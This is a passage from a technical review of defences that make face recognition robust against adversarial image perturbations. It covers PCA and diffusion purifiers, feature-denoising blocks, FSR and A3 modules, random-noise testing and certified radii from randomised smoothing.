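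The selection improves on fixed PCA. The equal error rate is 1.95% on clean LFW pairs and 29.77% under the PGD attack from the table, so the method removes almost as much of the perturbation as projecting onto 200 fixed eigenvectors and loses far less of the face. Someone rebuilding it can leave out the denoising autoencoder that Ren and colleagues place in front of the selection network, since the clean rate without it was 1.94%.

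The choice of photographs for the PCA matters more. The error rate on clean MegaFace images was 10.41% with eigenvectors from LFW, compared with 3.78% with eigenvectors from MegaFace. On a test set that pairs frontal photographs with profiles, the clean error rate was 20.28% with the LFW eigenvectors, compared with 3.29% for ArcFace without the defence. LFW consists mostly of frontal faces, and a projection cannot produce a profile from eigenvectors computed on so few of them. The eigenvectors for such a purifier should therefore come from photographs taken by the system's own cameras, with the head positions typical of its use.

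### Adding identity to the reward

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, keep the projection and change the way the network learns to select. Their terms come from immunology: a perturbation is an antigen and a set of eigenvectors is an antibody. The score for a set a is

s(a) = 8 · cos(f(x̂), f(x)) − ‖x̂ − x‖₂ − 0.003 · |a|

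where |a| is the number of eigenvectors in the set. The first term compares the embedding of the purified image with that of the clean photograph, so the training now measures identity. The weights fix the exchange rate. Dropping 100 eigenvectors gains 0.3 points, which pays for a fall of about 0.04 in the cosine if the pixel error stays the same.

After 50,000 training steps on clean photographs, the network also trains on attacked ones for 250,000 steps. The training program generates these FGSM attacks against the embedder and a copy of the purifier, whose weights slowly follow those of the purifier being trained. To help with the selection, the network compares its description of the current photograph with each of 128 stored noise patterns and passes on a weighted sum.

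The trade-off shows in the number of eigenvectors selected, which rose to about 1,100 while the network only had to reproduce clean faces and fell to about 500 once the attacks began. By the end, the sets selected for two photographs differed in about 200 eigenvectors on average. If each set has 500, they share about 400, so the selection is less specific to each photograph than the comparison with antibodies suggests.

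The error rate on clean LFW photographs fell to 1.01%, about half that of perturbation inactivation. Training on attacked photographs contributed little to this, since the rate was 1.04% without them, but it reduced the error rate under defence-unaware PGD from 40.60% to 14.19%. The identity term is the most likely reason for the improvement on clean photographs, but Ren and colleagues also changed the selection network and took the eigenvectors from a larger collection, CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities. None of their comparisons removes the identity term alone. The failures they show are three turned heads and a partly covered face, and for the turned heads they too blame eigenvectors from mostly frontal photographs.

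### Redrawing the face from a thumbnail

A linear projection fills the gaps with the average face. A generator, a network that produces images from short codes, can fill them with sharp and plausible detail. Defense-GAN, an earlier defence, searches for the code whose image is closest to the input and passes that image on. Zhou, Liang and Chen report in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* that this fails on faces because the generator has to produce the entire image from the code alone. In their examples, the output no longer shows the same person.

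Their own defence, A-VAE, gives the generator a small version of the photograph to work from. It is a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a range of possible codes for each image and the decoder turns any code from that range into an image. Purification has four steps:

1. The software shrinks the crop from 128 by 128 pixels to 32 by 32, which leaves one sixteenth of the pixels.
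2. The encoder turns the thumbnail into a range of codes, and the software draws 1,000 of them. It clips them to stay near the codes that are most common for clean faces.
3. The decoder produces a face of 128 by 128 pixels from each code. A direct connection carries coarse features of the thumbnail to the decoder, while the code controls the details.
4. The software measures the pixel distance from each of the 1,000 faces to the original input and gives the nearest one to the embedder.

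The last step compares the candidates with the attacked photograph, but the attack has little influence on the choice. For a candidate g,

‖g − x′‖² = ‖g − x‖² − 2(g − x) · δ + ‖δ‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, and the middle term is small unless the difference between the candidate and the clean face lines up with the perturbation. The chosen candidate is therefore nearly always close to the one nearest the clean photograph. But the nearest face in pixels may not be the nearest in identity, because the codes change the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, which contribute little to pixel distance.

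A variational autoencoder normally trains with a pixel reconstruction loss, which penalises any difference between output and input. Zhou and colleagues leave it out because it rewards the network for preserving everything it receives. In training that means clean faces, but in use it would include the perturbation. They replace it with an adversarial loss. A second network, the discriminator D, tries to tell real photographs from the generator's output G(x), and the generator tries to fool it:

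min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))

The KL term measures how far the distribution of codes q(z|x) for an image is from a standard normal distribution. This objective does not require the output to show the same person as the input, because the discriminator scores each image separately. Zhou and colleagues still expect the generator to use the thumbnail, because doing so makes a realistic face easier to produce.

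The ablation by Zhou and colleagues only weakly supports replacing the pixel loss with an adversarial loss. Under an 8-step FGSM attack, accuracy was 75.3% with the adversarial loss alone and 72.7% with both losses. Clean accuracy was about 96% in both cases. With the pixel loss alone, accuracy under attack was only 38.2%. But Zhou and colleagues gave that version the full 128-by-128 image because it could not produce sharp faces from a thumbnail, so the larger input may well have caused the drop.

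Zhou and colleagues also varied the input size directly, with generators for inputs of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels on a side. Accuracy on clean genuine pairs rose with input size, but so did the gap between clean and attacked pairs. The embeddings of 128 different reconstructions of one photograph varied most for the small inputs, which left the generator the most detail to fill in. At 16 pixels the generator seemed to ignore the input and draw an arbitrary face, while at 128 it could copy the input, including the perturbation. They chose 32 pixels.

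Even at 32 pixels, the loss of identity is noticeable. On unattacked LFW pairs, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1%, the share of genuine pairs accepted fell from 99.2% to 92.7%, while the share of impostor pairs rejected rose from 99.2% to 100%. We would expect this if the invented details move each embedding away from the real person's, which lowers the scores of genuine pairs and seldom makes strangers look alike.

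These defences assume that an attacked image lies outside the set of plausible faces. An attacker with access to the generator can, instead of altering pixels, search for a code that produces a face the embedder misidentifies. Replacing this image with the nearest one the generator can produce changes nothing, because the generator can already produce it. A-VAE therefore draws its codes at random from the common range instead of searching for the best match as Defense-GAN does. This solves only part of the problem, since some of the attacker's faces looked clearly different from the original person and A-VAE could not recover them. It is debatable whether any purifier should, because an image that looks like somebody else contains no sign of who the original person was.

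### Adding noise and running it backwards

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels, from barely visible to overwhelming. Generators use it to turn pure noise into an image in many small steps. Nie and colleagues' DiffPure (2022) uses it for purification by starting part of the way along:

1. Add Gaussian noise of a chosen standard deviation σ to the photograph.
2. Lower the noise level in small steps. At each step the network estimates the clean image, and the software moves the current image part of the way towards the estimate.
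3. When the noise level reaches zero, give the image to the embedder.

Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, write the version of the reverse process without fresh noise as a differential equation. For noise that is simply added to the image, one step that lowers the noise level from σ to σ − Δ is

x ← x + (Δ/σ) · (D*(x) − x)

where D* is the ideal denoiser of the previous section at noise level σ. A single step with Δ = σ gives the output of that denoiser, which is an average and therefore blurred. Many small steps give a sharp image because each new estimate starts from the details that the last one brought out.

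Adding noise helps DiffPure remove a perturbation by changing how the denoiser treats the image. At a high noise level, the denoiser suppresses variation along every direction in which clean faces vary little, and most of the perturbation lies in such directions. The noise does not literally hide the perturbation, as the usual explanation claims. *Iterative Window Mean Filter* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested DiffPure on faces with σ = 0.15 against attacks with a budget of 0.03. On a colour crop, such a perturbation can have a length of 5.8 in a single direction, where the noise typically reaches only 0.15 if both numbers use the same scale.

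The Gaussian example of the previous section shows what this does to a face. Suppose that photographs vary by τ steps along some direction. The reverse process then keeps a fraction τ/√(τ² + σ²) of whatever the input contains along it:

| Noise added | Coarse structure, τ = 100 | Fine detail, τ = 20 | Faint detail, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 99.9% | 97% | 37% |
| 20 steps | 98% | 71% | 10% |
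| 38 steps | 93% | 47% | 5% |

The last row corresponds to σ = 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The output still varies by τ in every column, because the process turns the added noise into new detail that replaces what was lost. At 38 steps, more than three quarters of the variance in the fine detail comes from the added noise. The result is a sharp face with invented details that change from run to run.

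Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in practice. More noise lowered the similarity scores of both clean and attacked photographs, and a middle level gave the best results. Noise at σ = 0.15 did little damage to identity, raising the false non-match rate only from 0.28% to 0.38% at the undefended system's threshold. But at that threshold, 69.4% of the impersonations computed with SGADV, an iterated gradient attack designed for faces, still succeeded.

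The developer also has to choose σ without knowing how strong the attacks will be. Wang and colleagues tested DiffPure at a stricter threshold against APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. With the same σ throughout, DiffPure let through 1.4% of impersonations at half the usual perturbation budget, 17.4% at the full budget and 92.8% at twice the budget. More noise would help against the stronger attacks, but every ordinary photograph would lose more detail.

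### Blurring before adding the noise

Wang and colleagues remove part of the perturbation before the diffusion model starts, which leaves less for the diffusion noise to remove. Their iterative window mean filter picks a random position in the image, replaces all nine values in a 3-by-3 window with their mean, and repeats this at other random positions, for each colour channel in turn. Where windows overlap, later ones use values that earlier ones have already averaged. The number of windows per channel is λ times the number of pixels, so with λ = 0.25, a crop of 112 by 112 pixels gets 3,136 windows per channel.

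Averaging works well on perturbations that change sign from pixel to pixel. The mean is off by only ε/9 if five of the nine values are up by ε and four are down by ε, but it is off by the full ε if all nine are up, so smooth perturbations get through. The windows are also placed at random, so some pixels are missed. At λ = 0.25, an average of 2.25 windows cover each pixel, but the probability that none covers a given pixel is about e^(−2.25), so roughly a tenth of the pixels stay as they were. Wang and colleagues say that every pixel changes at least once when 9λ is greater than 2, but that condition only ensures that the average number of windows covering a pixel is above two.

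The full method, IWMF-Diff, combines the filter with a diffusion model:

1. Blur the photograph with the filter at λ = 0.25.
2. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15.
3. Run the reverse process with DDRM, a diffusion method for restoring damaged images, using a model trained on CelebA. DDRM also pulls each intermediate image back towards the noisy input.

Gaussian noise has to be added after the blur filter because the diffusion model has learned to remove only that kind of noise and does nothing useful without it. Wang and colleagues measured the equal error rate for clean genuine pairs against SGADV impersonations. It was 6.36% with the filter alone and 6.34% with the filter followed by diffusion without noise. Noise and diffusion without the filter, which is DiffPure, gave 5.00%, and all three together gave 3.22%.

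The filter is sensitive to its settings. Using windows of 5 by 5 pixels raised the full method's error rate from 3.22% to 20.86%. Visual inspection would not have reliably found the right size, because at 5 pixels people could no longer recognise the faces, yet clean photographs still scored above the undefended system's threshold. A developer should therefore tune a purifier on the scores of clean and attacked pairs rather than on how natural its output looks.

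### Shortening the way back

The many small steps of the reverse process take seconds per photograph. Huang and colleagues' purifier, DBLP, is a network trained to jump from a noisy image to a clean one in one step or a few, which brings the time down to about 0.2 seconds. It works on a compressed version of the image, z₀. An ordinary diffusion model trains on z₀ plus noise. DBLP's training images also contain a computed attack a:

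z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n + c_t · a

Here n is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises to its maximum T. The weight c_t is zero for the clean image and grows with t until, at T, the attack is as strong relative to z₀ as it was in the attacked photograph. The network therefore learns a path that starts with the attack present and ends without it, whereas DiffPure relies on noise to make clean and attacked images similar enough. Huang and colleagues point out that achieving this similarity takes so much noise that much of the image's content is lost.

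On CIFAR-10, a classifier defended by DBLP was right on 94.8% of clean images, compared with 96.4% without a defence and 92.5% with DiffPure. Applying DBLP to face recognition would require a change in training, because Huang and colleagues compute the attack from a classifier's output and the correct label. Training could instead use an attack on the similarity score.

Fewer steps also leave less opportunity to rebuild detail, so DBLP guides the network with edge maps of the input at several scales. On a face, these would help keep the outlines of the eyes and mouth in place. But the maps are made from the unpurified photograph, so an attack that alters those edges could also affect the purified image through the maps.

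## Denoising the features inside the network

Denoising autoencoders and purifiers are meant to remove a perturbation before it reaches the embedder, but whatever they miss can grow from layer to layer. A feature-denoising block sits between the layers, where the perturbation has already grown. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the block in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* after looking at feature maps. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter in a layer outputs. A layer has many such maps, called channels.

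In one example from Xie and colleagues, a classifier mistook an attacked photograph of a digital clock for a space heater. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The change is hard to see in the pixels but obvious in the middle of the network. The clean photograph's feature map is active mostly on meaningful parts of the image, while the attacked one's is active all over, including in irrelevant regions. This evidence is visual. Xie and colleagues say they could not find a fair way to measure feature noise across networks, because adding a denoising block and retraining changes the scale of all the features.

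### How the block works

The block takes the features x of any layer and processes them in three steps:

1. A filter computes a smoothed copy y of the features.
2. A 1-by-1 convolution W mixes the channels of y at each position, without looking at neighbouring positions.
3. A residual connection adds the result to the original features, so the output is z = x + Wy.

The filter that worked best is the non-local mean. It replaces the features at each position i with a weighted average over all positions j in the map:

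yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the vector of all channel values at position i. In the version that Xie and colleagues call Gaussian, the weight is

w(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d)

where θ and φ are learned linear maps, d is the number of channels and C is the sum of the weights. Positions with similar features therefore count most, wherever they are in the image. A simpler version uses the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ as the weight and divides by the number of positions. It has nothing to learn and performed almost as well.

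Xie and colleagues also tried three local filters, each covering a 3-by-3 patch. The bilateral filter uses the same similarity weights within the patch, the mean filter weights all nine positions equally, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel.

This example compares the filters on five positions with two channels, one that responds to eye corners and one to skin. Position 1 is an eye corner and the rest are skin, but an attack has added a false eye signal of 1 at position 5. If θ and φ leave the features unchanged, the weights for position 5 are 5% for the eye corner, 19% for each of the three clean skin positions and 38% for position 5 itself. The table gives the eye value and then the skin value. The mean and median filters treat the five positions as one patch.

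| Position | Before | Non-local mean | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, eye corner | 2, 0 | 1.58, 0.59 | 0.60, 1.60 | 0, 2 |
| 2 to 4, skin | 0, 2 | 0.28, 1.97 | 0.60, 1.60 | 0, 2 |
| 5, attacked skin | 1, 2 | 0.48, 1.91 | 0.60, 1.60 | 0, 2 |

The non-local mean halves the false signal and keeps most of the real eye signal, but it spreads some of the false signal into the clean skin. The mean filter makes all five positions identical. The median filter removes the attack completely, but it also removes the eye corner.

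The block smooths less than its filter alone because the residual connection adds the original features back. At position 5, the false signal is 50% of the skin signal in the original features and 25% in the filtered copy. In the block's output, it is 38% if W passes the copy on unchanged and 31% if W triples it. Training sets this balance. Removing the 1-by-1 convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the residual connection the network failed to train.

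### How much the blocks add on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues added a denoising block at the end of each of the four stages of layers in ResNet-152, an image classifier, and trained the whole network adversarially. For each batch of photographs, they ran 30 steps of PGD against the current network, including the blocks, and updated the weights using only the attacked images. Training ResNet-152 this way without the blocks took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

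The main result was 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 16 intensity levels, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier defence. The denoising blocks contributed only 3.2 points of this 27.8-point gain. The other 24.6 came from better training and a different network, since Xie and colleagues' adversarial training brought a ResNet-152 without the blocks to 52.5%.

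| Adversarially trained network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | Five transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| With four non-local blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% |

The PGD attacks here are adaptive because the gradient passes through the denoising blocks. The last column uses five attacks from a 2017 competition, each with a budget of 32 steps, and counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all five. Liao and colleagues' entry, which won that competition with a denoiser in front of the classifier, scored 0.04% on this test.

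The filtering accounts for some of the gain. Blocks with the 1-by-1 convolution but no filter reached 44.1% in the last column, 2.3 points below the non-local blocks. The three local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the blocks with no filter, although they helped against adaptive PGD.

It is less clear that the blocks help by removing an attacker's noise. They raised accuracy on clean photographs, which contain no such noise, by 3.0 points, almost as much as under attack. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was 84% of clean accuracy without the blocks and 85% with them. Plausibly, the blocks mainly make adversarial training less damaging to the classifier. Training on attacked images had cut the plain network's clean accuracy from 78.9% to 62.3%, and the blocks recovered some of that loss.

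The gain may also depend on the data. In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested the block on CIFAR-10 with a smaller ResNet, again with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack. The block raised accuracy on this test from 44.1% to 44.6%.

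### Blocks without adversarial training

A developer could install the blocks and train only on clean images, which avoids most of the computation. Xie and colleagues trained networks this way but tested them only on clean images, where every version was within 0.2 points of the plain ResNet-152. We can only infer from the design how such a network would perform under attack.

A denoising block trained only on clean images would probably add little robustness, because this training does not push W to give the filtered copy more weight, and the residual connection carries the perturbation past the filter. Like the window mean filter, the block would still weaken noise that varies from position to position, which might help against an attack computed on a network without the blocks. But every step of the block is differentiable, so an adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation that shifts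 similar positions in the same direction.

Adversarial training changes much more than the denoising blocks. The earlier layers can learn to amplify the perturbation less, W can learn how much smoothing the attacks require, and the later layers adjust to the perturbation that remains. Blocks trained only on clean images apply a fixed kind of smoothing, and the ImageNet figures are not evidence for their effectiveness.

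### Moving the blocks into a face embedder

ArcFace usually runs on a ResNet with four stages, so the denoising blocks can go in the same places. For a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the feature maps at the ends of the stages are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide. The non-local mean compares every position with every other, which takes 9.8 million weights for the first map and 2,401 for the last. When Xie and colleagues put a block after every residual block, they had to shrink the maps for this comparison to make training feasible.

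The blocks cannot be added to a trained embedder without retraining it. If W is zero, the block returns its input unchanged and provides no defence. With any other W, the later layers receive features they were not trained on. Xie and colleagues trained all layers together, and a face recognition version would need the same training, using attacks on either the similarity score or ArcFace's classification loss. The new embeddings would not be comparable with the old ones, so the operator would also have to recompute every reference embedding from the original photographs.

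When the embedder cannot be retrained, the denoiser has to stay outside it, but the denoiser's training can still use features. For example, ResGN, a 2019 network that cleans face photographs before verification, is trained with a pixel loss, a texture loss from VGG-Face and a verification loss from FaceNet, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020).

Another option is to repair the encoder's output. *Enhanced Countering Adversarial Attacks via Input Denoising and Feature Restoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts a denoiser before a classifier's encoder and a second network, the restorer, after it. The restorer trains on mixtures of correctly and incorrectly classified embeddings and learns to make them all classifiable. In face recognition, if an impersonation gives the attacker's photograph the same embedding as a real photograph of the victim, no restorer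 can separate the two, because it receives identical inputs.

Smoothing may also work poorly for faces. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that a denoising filter can remove information the classifier needs. In the five-position example, suppose that the extra 1 at position 5 came from a mole instead of an attack. The non-local mean would still reduce it to 0.48. A classifier can tell a clock from a heater without such details, but two people may differ in little else. The residual connection preserves some of the detail, but also some of any attack.

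The ImageNet tests also leave out dodging. Their PGD attacks aim at a wrong class drawn at random, which corresponds roughly to impersonating a random person. Dodging is closer to an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class and is therefore harder to resist. Ren and colleagues tested the block on faces, and their error rates appear with the other attack results in later sections.

### Switching off disturbed filters

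An older method, designed for faces, changes the trained weights only by setting some of them to zero. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, detect a distorted photograph from its features, then switch off the filters that distortions disturb most.

For the detector, they averaged each layer's features over 40,000 undistorted face photographs. The software measures how far a new photograph's features are from the average in each layer:

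Ψ = Σ |a − μ| / (|a| + |μ|)

where a is a feature value, μ is its average and the sum runs over the layer. VGG-Face gives 20 such distances, and a simple classifier uses them to decide whether the photograph is distorted. It was right for at least 99.7% of photographs in one test collection, PaSC, and for 84% to 87% in another, MEDS. Very bright or dark photographs caused false alarms. Most of the distortions were crude, such as black grid lines, noise in random pixels or a bar across the eyes, though Goswami and colleagues also tested the detector on DeepFool and on universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker can add to any photograph.

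To choose the filters, they compared each filter's response to a distorted photograph with its response to the original, and added up the differences over a training set. In the layers with the highest totals, the software sets the weights of the most affected filters to zero. It does this only for photographs that the detector has flagged, and also applies a 5-by-5 median filter to the image. The share of genuine pairs accepted, at a false match rate of 1%, was:

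| Embedder and test set | Original | Distorted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5% | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3% | 41.6% | 61.3% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3% | 14.6% | 24.8% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4% | 30.5% | 40.6% |

The correction recovers between 21% and 41% of the loss, but the median filter could account for some or even most of this, so it is unknown how much comes from switching off the network's filters. The filter scoring is also fairly crude. It does not divide the change by the filter's normal output, so filters with large outputs tend to rank high, and it ignores how much each filter helps to tell people apart. Goswami and colleagues report no attack by someone who knows which filters are switched off. Such an attacker could run PGD on the network with those filters set to zero.

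### Repairing features instead of discarding them

A disturbed feature may still carry useful information, and several later methods try to recover it. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019) keeps a pre-trained classifier and adds small trainable units to at most six of its layers, where they repair the half of the activations most susceptible to attack. On ImageNet it beat earlier defences by more than 10% in restored accuracy. However, those tests used universal perturbations, which usually do less damage than an attacker can do with a perturbation computed for a particular photograph.

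Kim and colleagues' module, feature separation and recalibration (FSR), decides afresh for each image which features to repair. One small network gives every feature value a score m between 0 and 1, where 1 means robust. Another, R, computes a correction for the rest:

output = x + (1 − m) · R((1 − m) · x)

An extra classifier guides the training. It has to predict the correct class from the robust part m · x, the most likely wrong class from the remainder (1 − m) · x, and the correct class from the remainder after correction. Like Xie and colleagues' block, the module adds a correction to the original features and is trained with the rest of the network on attacked images.

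On CIFAR-10, FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.1% to 46.4%. When Kim and colleagues discarded the non-robust features instead of correcting them, accuracy was 45.0%, so the correction accounts for more than half of the gain. Accuracy on clean images fell from 85.0% to 81.5%, which they attribute to the module searching for harmful features in images that have none. *Supplementary Materials* (2023), by Kim, Cho and colleagues, compares different positions for the module in the network. It helped most after the last stage, but after the first stage it made the network slightly less robust than having no module.

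Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained FSR in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* and obtained a smaller gain, from 44.3% to 45.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, FSR made a larger network less robust. The two FSR results on CIFAR-10 differ by half a point, which is as large as the whole gain from Xie and colleagues' block on the same data.

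Their own module, A3, only rescales channels. It selects some of them with a learned mask m, adds up the sizes of all activations (s₁) and of those in the selected channels (s₂), and computes

k = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The module then multiplies the selected channels by 1 − k and the others by k. If the selected channels hold half of a total of 1,000, k is 0.90, so the module cuts them to a tenth and leaves the others almost intact. During training, it also runs in reverse and amplifies the selected channels, and the loss is lower when the attenuated version classifies better than the amplified one.

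A3 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 58.7%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.3% to 47.3%. When Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off after training, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 46.7%, so most of the reliable gain comes from how training changed the rest of the network. Accuracy under PGD dropped to 51.6%. The rescaling thus seems to hamper PGD far more than it protects the image, even though the module passed the team's checks for gradient masking.

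Attacks mainly disturb high-frequency features, which change quickly from one position to the next and carry fine detail. Some defences filter these features out. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) instead separates them, corrects them with a three-layer network and adds them back to the low-frequency features. This may suit faces better than smoothing, since similar people differ in fine detail.

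Kim et al. and Gonçalves et al. tested their modules on small images of objects and house numbers, not faces. Both methods need class labels in training, which ArcFace's training already provides. If FSR were trained on faces with these labels, the most likely wrong class would be the most similar other person in the training set, so the module would learn to find the features that make those two people look alike. The classifier experiments do not show whether the learned corrections would work for people outside that set.

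## Testing against random noise, and what it can guarantee

A random-noise test needs only pairs of photographs and the similarity scores the face recognition software gives them. The test is worth running because cameras produce noise, especially in poor light, and a denoiser that can't handle this noise has a basic fault.

The developer takes a few thousand genuine and impostor pairs and adds Gaussian noise to one photograph in each, at standard deviations of, say, 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The zero level shows what the denoiser does to clean photographs. At every other level, the developer draws fresh noise several hundred times for each pair, and the software scores each noisy photograph with and without the denoiser. The developer then plots the scores of genuine and impostor pairs at each level and counts how many fall on the wrong side of the threshold used for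 clean photographs.

Some pairs score higher than others whatever the noise, and the score of a single pair also changes from draw to draw. One draw per pair can't separate these two sources of variation, so repeated draws are necessary. With many draws, the developer can calculate for each pair how far the noise moves the average score and how widely the scores spread around that average.

If none of N random perturbations makes a pair fail, the failure rate for that pair is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. If 100,000 draws produce no failures, then fewer than about 0.003% of random perturbations make the pair fail. This does not rule out an attack, because an attacker needs only one such perturbation.

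### Why passing says little about attacks

Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the d pixel values. For a small perturbation δ,

s(x + δ, r) ≈ s(x, r) + g · δ

A perturbation δ of length L moves the score most when it points along the gradient, by L‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length typically moves it by L‖g‖/√d. An aligned colour crop has d = 37,632 values, so the random perturbation's effect is smaller by a factor of about 194, as in the earlier comparison with random sign changes. That comparison assumed gradient entries of similar size, but when length is measured in the L2 norm, the factor is the same for any gradient.

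Testing more draws of random noise hardly helps. About one draw in 1,000 reaches 1.6% of the attacker's effect, one in 100,000 reaches 2.2%, and one in a billion reaches 3.1%. The chance that a draw reaches 10% is less than one in 10^80.

The spread of the scores is more useful than the number of failures. Under noise of standard deviation σ, the scores of one pair spread by about σ‖g‖, and multiplying this by √d estimates how far an attack of the same length as the noise could move the score. In the earlier example, the spread was 0.0018, and multiplying it by √d, about 194, gives the 0.35 change that stopped the pair from matching. If the developer measures the spread after denoising, the estimate applies to an attacker who knows the denoiser. The estimate is rough because the score does not stay linear over such a distance.

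### Random noise on face embedders

The idea of an immune space came from a random-noise test on ArcFace. Ren and colleagues took one genuine and one impostor pair from LFW and drew 10,000 noise samples for the bottom, the middle and the top of the crop, and for the whole image. All samples had the same length, 0.04 in their units. Noise at the top had the least effect. Noise at the bottom or in the middle spread the scores much more widely and moved the peaks of the two distributions away from the clean score in opposite directions.

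The linear formula explains the difference in spread by the size of the gradient, which is larger in the lower and middle parts of the face. An attacker would therefore gain more there too. The formula does not explain why the peaks moved, because linear changes average to zero. At this noise level the curvature of the score also matters, which is a reason to report the average as well as the spread. Ren and colleagues say that other pairs behave similarly but show only these two.

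Ren and colleagues also compared random search with PGD against ArcFace protected by their own defence, perturbation inactivation. This was a check for gradient masking, since a random search that beats PGD would suggest that PGD's gradients are useless. For each genuine LFW pair, they tried 100,000 random perturbations with a budget of 0.01 and counted a success if any pushed the score below 0. Random search succeeded on 0.27% of pairs, or about 8 of 3,000. PGD, computed against the defended system with the same budget, succeeded on 3.10%, or 93 pairs. The random successes were all on pairs that already scored near or below 0 without any attack, so the noise had little effect even on those.

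The gap also appears when the attacker may change only a small part of the image. In *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) tested a face embedder they had trained on attacked images, with no denoiser. They measured the chance that a random genuine pair scores better than a random impostor pair, which was 0.978 on clean photographs. The attacker could fill a mask shaped like an eyeglass frame with any pattern. An impostor who chose the best of 1,000 random patterns lowered the figure to 0.973, while a pattern computed from the gradient lowered it to 0.868. The mask covers 2.6% of a 64-by-64 image, about 320 colour values, so the factor √d is only about 18 here. The linear formula is only a guide for such large changes, but random patterns still had very little effect. Uniform noise of up to 10 steps over the whole image lowered the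 figure to 0.965.

### A denoiser that passes one test and not the other

Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits with random noise and placed it before a classifier. He reports that it removes random noise very well, but shows this only in pictures. With the autoencoder in place, the classifier was right on 95% of clean digits, 84% of FGSM images and 65% of PGD images. Digits are far simpler than faces, so these figures are weak evidence about face recognition. The autoencoder had also trained briefly on attacked images, which should have narrowed the gap between clean and attacked accuracy.

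An older experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014), an autoencoder trained only on Gaussian noise removed adversarial noise almost as well as one trained on the attacks themselves. The paper's explanation is that this adversarial noise had a simple structure and lay mostly in high frequencies, since plain blurring also weakened it. Training on random noise can thus help against some attacks, particularly those whose pattern any smoothing would disturb. The paper also found that adding Gaussian noise to an attacked image did not undo the attack. The dimension argument predicts this, because random noise has almost no component along the attack and so cannot cancel it.

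### How averaging over noise gives a guarantee

Random noise can do more than test a system. In randomised smoothing, the software adds noise as part of every decision. It makes many noisy copies of the new photograph, denoises each one, scores each against the reference photograph and compares the average with the threshold:

s̄(x) = E[ f(D(x + n)) · f(r) ]

where n is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

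The noisy copies of a clean photograph x form a cloud around x, and those of an attacked photograph x + δ form a cloud of the same shape around x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds largely overlap, so the average embedding of the denoised copies cannot differ by much between them, whatever the denoiser and the embedder do with any single copy.

To turn this into a bound, rescale the average score to p = (1 + s̄)/2, which lies between 0 and 1. In the worst case, every copy on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ scores 1 and every copy on the other side scores −1. A share p of the clean cloud lies on the good side, so the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attack moves the cloud ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards the bad side. This gives

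s̄(x + δ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹((1 + s̄(x))/2) − ‖δ‖/σ ) − 1

For a genuine pair and a threshold t, the average score therefore cannot fall below t as long as ‖δ‖ is at most

R = σ · [ Φ⁻¹((1 + s̄)/2) − Φ⁻¹((1 + t)/2) ]

R is called the certified radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind, for classifiers. The guarantee places no conditions on the network being smoothed, so that network can include a denoiser. It holds against every perturbation within the radius, even if the attacker knows the whole system, whereas a defence that survives a particular attack may still fail against a stronger one.

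Take an average score of 0.6, a threshold of 0.2 and noise of σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = 0.25 × (0.842 − 0.253) ≈ 0.147

This radius is very small. An attack that changes every value of the crop by 8/255 has an L2 length of 194 × 8/255, or about 6.1, some 40 times the radius. Spread evenly, a perturbation of length 0.147 changes each value by 0.19 steps, less than the 0.79 steps that dodging typically needed against undefended ArcFace in Yang and colleagues' tests. The certificate looks better against changes concentrated in a few pixels, as it allows a single value to change by 37 steps.

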